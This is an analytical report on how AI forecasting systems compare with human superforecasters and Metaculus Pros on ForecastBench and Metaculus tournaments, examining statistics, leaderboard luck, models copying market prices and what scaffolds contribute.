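No recent system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in October 2025 that even GPT-4.5, released that February, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through the models in between. Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' results come from a single point in time. The institute lists this among its caveats and says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

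The institute uses the difficulty adjustment to address this objection. On market questions, the adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The comparison is unfair to the newer systems if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and unfair to the superforecasters if the newer questions come from markets with fewer or less careful traders. Dominus checked a narrower concern, that the superforecasters benefited from a question set with many market prices near 50%, where forecasters generally do better relative to the market. Adjusting for the mix of prices changed their expected score by only 0.0006, compared with their lead over the market of 0.0173.

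The small number of human forecasts is a bigger weakness. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved, yet these make up half of their overall score. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on them, ahead of the market's 0.100, and the 95% interval for their lead is 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system leads the market by 0.022 on its own questions, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.040. It ranks above the superforecasters because of a difference of about 0.005 between these two leads, which is only 0.4 standard errors if the two sets of questions are independent.

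Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", though the research behind superforecasting found that teams do better. The complaint is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues describe several days of shared forecasts and discussion. Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the ForecastBench average. These forecasters also challenge each other's reasoning and update their forecasts as news comes in. It is still fair to compare an AI system that answers once with people who answered once. But a client choosing between an AI system and a superforecasting team would want to know how well the team does when it works this way, which ForecastBench doesn't measure.

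The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but doesn't appear to have published results from it yet. The round would compare people and current systems on the same questions again. Good Judgment warns that a single new round would eventually become outdated too, and would prefer a continuous contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

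### Many entries and some luck

Before the parity announcement, the institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about when an AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Some who expected an early win added that it would prove little. One argued that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually beat the score by chance.

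The top entry on any leaderboard is likely to look better than it is, because luck helps decide which entry comes top. If ten entries are equally good and their luck is independent, the top score will be about 1.5 standard errors too good on average. The standard error for Cassi's system on market questions is about 0.009, so luck of this size would improve its score by about 0.013. That is more than half of its lead over the market and more than twice its lead over the superforecasters. The real effect may be smaller, because entries in the same round answer the same questions and so share much of their luck.

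The 50-day wait removes some flukes, but people still pick the top entry after seeing the scores, so its result may partly reflect luck. Luck is less likely to explain why systems from three different companies all ended up close to the superforecasters. The cleanest check would be to choose one system now and score it only on future rounds.

### Questions that reward looking things up

In September 2025, one dataset question was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A program can quickly look up how often swimming records are broken, and do similar research for hundreds of other questions. The superforecasters had nine days and had to work with many unfamiliar databases. The institute concedes that language models may have an advantage here. Good Judgment adds that developers can now study the templates and data sources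 in advance, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024.

But looking things up is a large part of forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by a skilled forecaster who has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. The author used to think that hard-to-quantify judgment mattered more than research, but now suspects that people often rely on it because proper research would take too long. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. On this view, parity on dataset questions is a real achievement in forecasting, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment without feedback, because a training program can check whether a model found the right table and calculated a frequency from it correctly.

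The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because many of them concern one-off events. But Good Judgment argues that some market questions are really dataset questions. Dominus also found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to improve on the market price.

Long-range questions have little effect on the results yet, because most of the questions scored so far had much earlier deadlines than the longest-range ones. A dataset question from the first round can have a deadline as late as 2034.

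### A single model against a group

One objection instead suggests that models are better than the leaderboard implies. A commenter, aog, pointed out in reply to Bastani and colleagues that the institute was comparing one model with the median of a group. A group's median usually beats its individual members, so GPT-4.5 could have trailed the superforecasters' median in October 2025 and still have been better than most individual superforecasters. The commenter suggested comparing one model with one person, or a group of models with a group of people.

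Cassi's system already combines several models, so the July result is close to a comparison between groups. But combining models doesn't guarantee a high score. In 2024, Karger and colleagues combined three models, using three prompts with each, and none of the combinations made their top ten.

### The market price in the prompt

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 led the market rankings even though several newer models had been added. It led because it had copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that the parity announcement didn't mention this, and that nobody had investigated whether the top systems were doing something similar.

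Dominus took up the question in August, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The adjusted score can be used to calculate how well a forecaster would do by copying the market price. Someone who always submitted the price from the prompt would have a Brier Index of 70.9. Someone who submitted the price from the day forecasts were due would get 72.3, because ten more days of news make the market more accurate. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices in 2024, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

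Most entries do no better than they would have by copying the market price in the prompt. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better. The test uses the adjusted score, which compares entries with the newer market price from the due date, so Dominus isn't quite right to say that these entries lost to the price they were shown. Someone who copied the price from the prompt would on average lose too. But a direct comparison with that older price gives a similar result. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no better than they would have by copying it.

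The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. They typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would score 70.9 by repeating the price, so they were apparently changing the market's forecast and making it worse. The figures are medians over about two years of rounds, so they include many old models and don't show what the best current ones can do alone.

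The failure to find an entry that beat the market is much weaker evidence than the long list of entries that lost to it. For a single entry to pass the correction, its p-value would have to be about 0.0001, and Dominus's method can't produce one below 0.0005. Cassi's system has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters 0.017, so each would count as beating the market if it were the only entry tested. Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had named both beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the standard of comparison. But the institute had picked out Cassi's system because of its high score, so naming it beforehand doesn't rule out that it came top partly by luck.

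Nobody seems to have reviewed the analysis, and its author is anonymous. But the institute publishes its data and scoring code, and Dominus gives enough detail to check some of the arithmetic. In August the market's average error was 0.0769. Adding the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gives 0.0596, which converts to the leaderboard's figure of 75.6. The benefit of seeing the price also fits the original paper, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it.

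A model's forecasts could add information to the market price even if they are less accurate than the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tests this on 25 ForecastBench rounds by comparing how well the price predicts outcomes alone and when combined with a model's forecast. Adding a model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, though this estimate comes from only 23 people and 56 questions.

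This can be true even though models that didn't see prices were improving by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard as of October 2025. Models can catch up with the information already reflected in market prices without finding anything new. The preprint is mostly about standard models with fairly simple prompts. The research systems that outside teams submitted did slightly better, but its authors consider this result fragile.

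Good Judgment's other evidence comes from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put 100% on a rate cut while the market was in the low nineties, and the Fed cut rates. One such success is very weak evidence that they forecast better than the market. A forecast of 93% would have had a Brier score of only 0.005, close to the perfect score of 0, while a forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible, if the Fed had not cut.

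### Which models have reached parity

The second premise of the argument from forecasting was that models improved quickly and now match the best people. ForecastBench supports the first half well. On dataset questions, which have no market price to copy, the best model in 2024 scored 0.138, behind the superforecasters' 0.118 (lower is better), and AI systems caught up within two years. These questions also depend the most on research and arithmetic.

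On market questions, the case that AI systems match superforecasters depends on a few top entries and on human forecasts of 57 questions. The best systems may well be as good as the superforecasters. Metaculus's tournaments, which have more recent human forecasts, also show a close contest. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the Pro forecasters' lead was not statistically significant. But Astral Codex Ten's claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people is too strong, at least for ForecastBench.

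The argument also requires that the models that match the best human forecasters learned to forecast without checked answers. This was supposed to be true of general-purpose models, whose makers mostly trained them for other things. On market questions, most of the general-purpose models that the institute tested were less accurate than the market price given in their prompt. The clearest case of parity is Cassi's system, which combines several models with searches and a final review of their reasoning, so its score can't show how much of the skill comes from the models themselves.

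## Metaculus tournaments between bots and people

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus avoids this time gap by running a tournament in which bots and Pro forecasters answer the same questions in the same week. (A bot here is a program that submits forecasts automatically, usually with one or more language models inside a scaffold.) The Pros finished ahead in all six comparisons from 2024 to summer 2026, but the last two were very close. Metaculus also lets bots enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, where their results look even better.

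### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus began the series in 2024 as the AI Benchmarking tournament and renamed it FutureEval in February 2026. According to Metaculus (2026), it has three parts. Developers enter their bots in tournaments with prizes of $175,000 a year, a separate leaderboard ranks major models that all receive the same prompt, and human forecasts provide the standard for both.

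The spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus reports that 173 bots took part, including more than 60 that it ran itself, and that 297 questions counted towards the scores. The questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March and what the average US petrol price would be in April. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later.

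Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus had picked mostly at random. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid these forecasts from the bots, which had to answer in the last 90 minutes of the three days. Metaculus scored both groups on their forecasts when the question closed. The bots could therefore use the latest news, while a Pro who had answered on the first day had to come back and update the forecast to do the same.

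Unlike ForecastBench, FutureEval doesn't give forecasters a market price, but bots can search for one. After the April to June 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed developers who had won prizes, and 7 of the 19 who answered said their bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. At least one developer had tried this and found it didn't help.

For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten bots, using the median on yes/no questions. It chooses the bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, much as it chooses the Pros by their past record. A mediocre bot may get onto the team through luck on those questions, but that luck doesn't improve its score against the Pros, so the comparison avoids one of the problems with ForecastBench's top entry.

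### Head-to-head and peer scores

Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms instead of squares. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to whatever actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the Pros forecast 80% and the bots forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13.4. If it doesn't happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or 40.5, because they gave that outcome 30% and the Pros gave it 20%. If 80% was the right probability, the bots lose 13.4 points four times in five and gain 40.5 once in five, which averages −2.6.

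On the same assumption, bots that always forecast 73% would average about −1.3, which is close to the bot team's actual score in spring 2026. Bots that always forecast 50% would average about −19, which is close to the team's score in the second quarter of 2025.

A peer score is the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. If three bots say 80%, 70% and 50% and the event happens, their peer scores are about 30, 10 and −40. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a bot's score falls when its rivals improve, even if its own forecasts stay just as good.

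Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the bots forecast 1%, the Pros forecast 10% and the event happens, the bots lose 230 points. One such question would lower the bots' average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, which is more than the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

### Results from 2024 to summer 2026

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
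|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

Over the first year, the bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros, which surprised Metaculus. The intervals overlap so much that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. Some of the site's users were more sceptical from the start. In Metaculus's *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament...* (2024), 42 forecasters gave a 19% chance that a first-placed bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast by the middle of 2025, and none did.

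The bots may still have been improving while their scores stayed flat, because the mix of questions changed. Metaculus points out that the 2024 comparisons had only yes/no questions, while those of 2025 also had numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were harder for bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −14.8 on yes/no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. The average for 2024 was about −10, so the new question types account for roughly half of the decline since then.

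The Pros may also have improved. They had practised together for a year, and those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

The falling rank of a Metaculus bot that changed very little is some evidence that the other bots were improving. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and finished 4th of 55 in the first tournament, 17th of 44 in the second, 44th of 45 in the third and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. The comparison is imperfect because Metaculus adjusted the bot's prompt and changed its news source, and GPT-4o itself changed slightly, but these changes are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

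The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain it either. Multiple-choice questions fell from 18% of the shared questions to 9%, but weighting the 2025 results by the 2026 mix would have raised the score only from −20.0 to −18.7. The improvement was probably less sudden than it looks, because Metaculus didn't compare bots with the Pros in the second half of 2025.

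The two teams' forecasts also became more alike. The standard deviation of the score across questions, calculated from the intervals, fell from about 42 points to about 18. This made the spring 2026 result much more precise than the earlier ones, although the number of shared questions rose only from 93 to 99. Better bots would produce this pattern, but so would easier questions, on which neither team was likely to make large errors. Metaculus ran a bot using OpenAI's o3 model and nearly the same prompt in both tournaments, so comparing that bot with the Pros in each would help separate the two explanations.

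With 99 questions, the spring tournament could show that the gap had shrunk but not whether the Pros or the bots were better. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did that spring, it would take about 840 questions for that lead to reach two standard errors.

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did better. This could happen if the Pros' forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%, since a forecaster who makes more extreme forecasts than an opponent often wins more questions but loses more heavily on the others.

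The bots' results also varied by question type. They scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but 3.47 on numeric ones. Without the numeric questions, their average would have been about −2.8. Numeric questions give bots some advantages unrelated to forecasting. A bot can submit a finely detailed probability distribution directly, while a person has to draw one on a screen. Some developers used this to put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be a whole number. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices them. Its system also rejects some of the worst numeric forecasts, so bots don't lose points for them. The bots' lead on numeric questions may also just be luck, since there were only 27 of them.

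Metaculus took several months to report all this. *FutureEval* (2026), a newsletter it sent during the summer tournament, still described the Pros as leading every season by a large margin. The spring tournament was already over, but Metaculus didn't publish its results until 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

In the summer results, published on 1 December 2026, Wilson reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team. Both this score (p = 0.935) and the change since spring (p = 0.784) are well within chance. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for the summer score, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the summer result is closer to zero but less precise. Combining the two seasons gives the bots an average of about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but the Pros could still be better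 by a useful margin. For example, if the Pros correctly give an event an 80% chance, a team that says 67% scores about −4 on average.

### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer 2026, only four did, though Pros still held six of the top ten places.

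These rankings make the Pros look better than the team comparison does, partly because each Pro could see the other nine Pros' forecasts before settling on a final answer, while the bots couldn't see each other's. A Pro's individual score therefore doesn't measure how well that person forecasts alone. Combining the Pros' forecasts also helps less than combining independent ones would, because the Pros have already borrowed from each other.

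Forming teams helped the bots more. In spring, the best bot on the qualifying questions scored −4.51 alone against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The order of individuals is much less certain than the team result. In spring, the leading Pro had an average peer score of 25.3 and the leading bot, GreeneiBot2, had 20.5, but their 95% intervals overlapped. The ranking also depends on how many questions each bot answered, because Metaculus ranks by total points. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen averaged 23.2, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth.

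A bot called cassi finished fourteenth, behind all ten Pros. It averaged 17.4 points, not far below the lowest-ranked Pro's 18.6. The bot shares its name with the company that ranks first on ForecastBench. The two results are compatible, since developers update their systems and ForecastBench announced its results several months later.

### Metaculus's own bots

Developers can change their models and scaffolds at any time, so it is hard to tell why their bots improve. Metaculus's own bots show progress in the models most clearly, because most of them differ only in the model they use. Each bot searches for news, gives a model a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and submits a combined forecast. The prompt has changed little since 2024, apart from additions for numeric and multiple-choice questions.

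These simple bots used to be among the best. One finished fourth in the first tournament, and others finished sixth, first and second in the next three. In autumn 2025, the best standard bot came 14th of 134, although a modified version with more elaborate search came tenth. Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which none of them reached the top ten. The best, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173.

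The bots' places depend on who else enters, and the models hadn't become worse. Metaculus concludes that developers had learned to build much better scaffolds. Newer models may also help explain the results, because Metaculus's bots kept the same models all season while other developers could switch. In a survey after the tournament, nine of the ten highest-placed developers who replied said they had used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, using GPT-5.4 best predicted a bot's results, but none of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

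Under the same prompt, newer models weren't always better. In a spring ranking of Metaculus's own bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The bot with o3, which had competed a year earlier, scored 8.5 and came fourth of 65. More reasoning time improved scores more consistently. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored higher in every case. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points with higher reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version.

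The difference between two bots' peer scores on the same questions is roughly their head-to-head score, so replacing o3 with GPT-5.1 added about 3 points. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, or about 8 points over the nine months between the last two comparisons of 2025 and early 2026. The bot team gained almost 19 points on the Pros over that time. Better models therefore probably explain less than half of the improvement, unless easier questions also narrowed the gap. The rest would have come mostly from better scaffolds and from choosing the ten bots from a larger field of developers.

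On FutureEval's continuous leaderboard, which uses the same kind of simple bot, the best model was still about 16 points behind the Pros in May 2026, roughly the same as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. When Metaculus launched the leaderboard in February, it projected that models would overtake the site's community forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In May, the best models were close to the community forecast, and a linear extrapolation of the results still had them passing the Pros around June 2027.

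Astral Codex Ten expects this sooner. In November 2026, it estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and predicted that they would match the best human forecasters by the end of the year. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because products like ChatGPT can now do far more research on their own than Metaculus's simple bots.

The distinction matters because the argument from forecasting concerns general-purpose models. Such a model, given one short prompt, still forecasts clearly worse than the Pros. But good scaffolds mostly use the same commercial models. Of the 19 prize-winning developers in the 2025 survey, only one used a model with extra training to make forecasts. Scaffolds alone therefore can't explain the close results of 2026, since a scaffold gets its judgments from the models it runs.

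### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a contest on Metaculus's main site that is open to anyone. The best AI entry came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth in autumn 2025. Telling the Future reports that Preseen came third in spring 2026. In summer 2026, AIs came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

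Metaculus's simple bots have done less well in the Cup than their overall ranks suggest, because the Cup ranks entrants by total points and most entrants answered only some of the questions. In spring 2026, a bot using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, which is in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is below the middle. The corresponding bot in autumn 2025 came 23rd of 539 overall and 23rd of the 42 who had answered that share of the questions.

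A Cup has only about 50 to 60 questions, too few to rank the leading forecasters reliably. In FutureEval's spring ranking, the top Pro's average score had a standard error of about 3.2 points over 99 questions. Over 55 questions, it would have been about 4.4, nearly the gap between first and tenth place in that ranking. If Cup scores vary as much, the best forecaster will often finish several places down, and a good one will sometimes win. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, calls these placings "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests.

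The best AI's rise from eighth to first over four Cups is better evidence than the win itself. But the best AI's place would tend to improve if more AIs entered each time, even if none of them got better. FutureEval avoids this problem by choosing its bot team before looking at the questions shared with the Pros.

The two competitions also compare bots with different groups of people. The Cup's entrants aren't necessarily among the world's best forecasters, so an AI can beat hundreds of them and still be worse than a team of Pros. In summer 2026, an AI won the Cup and the bot team trailed the Pros slightly, and these results can both accurately reflect how good bots are.

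The Cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the right answer for longer, whereas FutureEval scores only the forecast in place when a question closes. A bot can check the news every hour for months, which helps it a lot in the Cup but not in FutureEval. On its main site, Metaculus also reveals the community's combined forecast at some point after a question opens, so a bot can start from that forecast and adjust it. In FutureEval, the bots never see the Pros' answers.

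In Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, Scott Alexander invites AI agents to compete with people in the next big open contest, which has a $10,000 prize pool and about 35 questions that should all resolve by the end of 2027. Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. The contest will test forecasts up to a year ahead, compared with about four months in the Cup, but the final ranking will depend even more on luck because there are fewer questions.

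## How the systems arrive at their forecasts

The bots that now compete with Pros and superforecasters run searches, count past cases, forecast the same question many times, average the answers and sometimes look up the price on a prediction market. Few people would call this work judgment. The fourth premise of the argument from forecasting was that tournament questions demand the judgment that models supposedly lack. If most of the bots' accuracy comes from these steps, their results are weak evidence that models have that judgment.

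### Judgment and its substitutes

Judgment here means weighing evidence when no formula or source settles the matter. On the question about Kevin McCarthy, a forecaster could research which Republicans wanted to remove him and count how often the House had removed a Speaker before. That count gave a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) of zero. The forecaster still had to judge how likely the rebels were to force a vote within days, which neither the news nor the base rate could settle.

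Forecasting from past events often takes judgment, because the forecaster has to choose which events are similar enough to count. Averaging forecasts or copying a market price requires no judgment, but the result still reflects the judgment of whoever made the original forecasts. A system's forecasts can therefore reflect a lot of judgment even if the system contributes little of its own.

### Inside the AIA Forecaster

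*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The system runs ten copies of OpenAI's o3 model on each question. Each copy decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if needed, and gives a probability. The copies work separately, so one may find an article that the others miss.

Another copy of the model, the supervisor, then reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts and looks for disagreements, for example about a base rate. It runs more searches to resolve them and proposes a new forecast. The system uses the new forecast if the supervisor rates its confidence in the change as high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.

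Finally, a fixed formula called Platt scaling moves the forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 80% becomes 92%. The Good Judgment Project corrected its averaged forecasts in a similar way, but Alur and colleagues found that even single forecasts from language models are too close to 50%. A model might give 60% when it should give 85%. They attribute this to training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

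On 498 questions from the ForecastBench round that the superforecasters answered, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The median member of the public scored 0.1451, and o3 without the scaffold scored 0.1221. So o3 alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the public and the superforecasters, and the scaffold accounted for the rest.

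This was a backtest, apparently the one that produced the scores of 0.108 and 0.111 mentioned earlier. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results leaked later information. In a version of the system without the last two steps, removing every response that their leak detector flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

The system did less well on questions from busy prediction markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 questions about politics, economics and AI on which people had traded at least 5,000 contracts, and had the system forecast each one on five dates. The system scored 0.1258, compared with 0.1106 for the market price.

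### What each step adds

Alur and colleagues also tested the steps separately on the ForecastBench questions. The improvements can't be added together, because the tests had different starting points.

| Step | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Letting each copy run its own searches | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
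| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Applying the formula to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Searching helped most, followed by the formula. Without the formula, the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters instead of slightly better. The formula would improve the superforecasters' scores too, but Alur and colleagues report that their system stayed ahead even with the exponent that gave the superforecasters their best scores.

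The supervisor seems to matter least. A plain average with the formula scored 0.1076, the same as the full system. On the busy markets, o3 scored 0.1242 without the supervisor, slightly better than the full system's 0.1258. Murphy (2026) reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that a similar supervisor did worse than a plain average in preliminary tests.

One of the rejected designs comes close to a test of judgment. Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts with their reasoning and pick the best one without searching further. Its picks scored 0.1191, compared with 0.1199 for a single forecast. Reading the arguments barely helped the model tell better forecasts from worse ones, though all ten came from the same model and may have differed little in quality. Another version could give any probability after reading the ten. It scored 0.1168, still worse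 than the plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. Only the supervisor that could look up more facts beat the average.

Searching made a much bigger difference in a live test than on ForecastBench, where the market prices in the prompt partly made up for missing news. In August 2025, the system forecast open markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 that closed by the end of the month, it scored 0.1002 with searches and 0.3609 without them. Answering 50% every time would have scored much better than 0.3609, so any judgment the model had was of no use here without recent news.

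### What the builders contribute

People design the scaffolds, so some of the judgment in a bot's forecasts could come from its builder. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in recent bot tournaments. Many were forecasters themselves and tried to give their bots the habits of good forecasters, such as starting from base rates and collecting independent opinions, but this often didn't help. A bot that combined 54 forecasts from low, middle and high scenarios finished in the top 25, while one that used a single model with no averaging finished in the top 15. A builder whose bot finished in the top five said that whenever he tried something fancy, it did worse than leaving the model alone.

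Metaculus found much the same when it surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament. Among 42 bots with enough forecasts to compare, a bot's score had almost no correlation with calculating explicit base rates (0.02) or having a model criticise its own forecasts (−0.07), and a slightly negative correlation with averaging several forecasts (−0.19). The positive correlations were mostly for gathering information, with 0.34 for checking similar questions or prediction markets and 0.33 for reading web pages directly. Hours of development had a correlation of 0.32. None of these correlations was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features tested, and builders who use one technique may differ in other ways.

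The survey's results conflict with those of Alur and colleagues on whether pushing forecasts away from 50% improves them. Bots in the survey that did this tended to score worse (−0.30). The reason may be that newer models' forecasts are already further from 50% than o3's. Murphy found no clear overall benefit from a similar correction with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though he had seen small gains with an older model.

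The builders Dhawka and colleagues interviewed complained most concretely about access to data. Useful numbers are often in interactive dashboards that a search engine can't read, or on sites that block bots. One builder reverse-engineered such sources and copied their data into his own database. The Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company Mantic gives its AI paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits by their past accuracy.

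Other parts of a scaffold can affect how a model weighs evidence. Murphy's system makes the model keep running notes with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, these notes raised the Brier Index on ForecastBench's market questions from 78.9 to 84.2 (higher is better) and reduced the typical spread between repeated forecasts from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they made no clear difference. The system's designer contributes a general way to organise evidence, but the model still has to decide how much weight to give the evidence on each question.

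Research and judgment can be closely mixed, as one builder's example shows. His bot faced a question that depended on how many cities a website would list on its map. It took an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It found that the page dated from 2022, looked up its author on LinkedIn, and learned that he had left the organisation around the time the updates stopped. It concluded that a new entry was very unlikely and put 90% on 29. Counting the dots and finding the author's profile were research. No source stated that the page was no longer maintained, so the bot had to infer it, and deciding on 90% took judgment. The builder later added the case to the bot's prompt as an example to follow, so he deserves some of the credit for later successes of this kind.

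### Analysis in place of judgment

In 2025 Robert de Neufville, the forecaster behind Telling the Future, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he said they had come close. He still thinks their judgment is generally worse than people's, because they lack the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this matters less, because people often use judgment only as a shortcut for slow research.

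One man says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. If such research makes good analysis unnecessary, a model with poor judgment can still forecast well.

De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he had publicly held the opposite view. The results from the AIA Forecaster fit his account, since searching helped it most and choosing between arguments helped it least. He says AI systems still sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. These are partly failures of judgment, and better access to documents wouldn't fix them.

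His argument makes the accuracy of AI systems easier to believe, but it weakens the fourth premise, because the more a forecasting question can be answered through patient research, the less we can learn about judgment from a good score on it.

### Matching a market and beating it

A system can do well on ForecastBench without a language model. Murphy built a baseline that repeats the market price on market questions and uses historical frequencies on dataset questions. It scored a Brier Index of 69.9 on two rounds from autumn 2025. Cassi's entry scored 70.8, which was not significantly better. Murphy's own system scored 73.3 and was the only one of the four he tested that clearly beat the baseline. However, he ran it after the events, while Cassi submitted its forecasts live. Most of his system's advantage came from dataset questions, and its lead over the market price on market questions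 could have been due to chance.

Good Judgment cites results like these to argue that a system can match a market's accuracy without being able to tell where the market is wrong. This is a fair objection to systems that start from the market price, but it is weaker against a system that reaches similar accuracy without seeing the price, because that system must have found much of the same information itself.

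The AIA Forecaster outscored market prices in two tests where it couldn't see them. Alur and colleagues ran it on 76 ForecastBench market questions and blocked the main prediction market sites. It scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). In the live test on 64 markets, again without seeing prices, it scored 0.1002 against the markets' 0.1111. Both samples are small and the leads may be luck, but copying market prices can't explain them.

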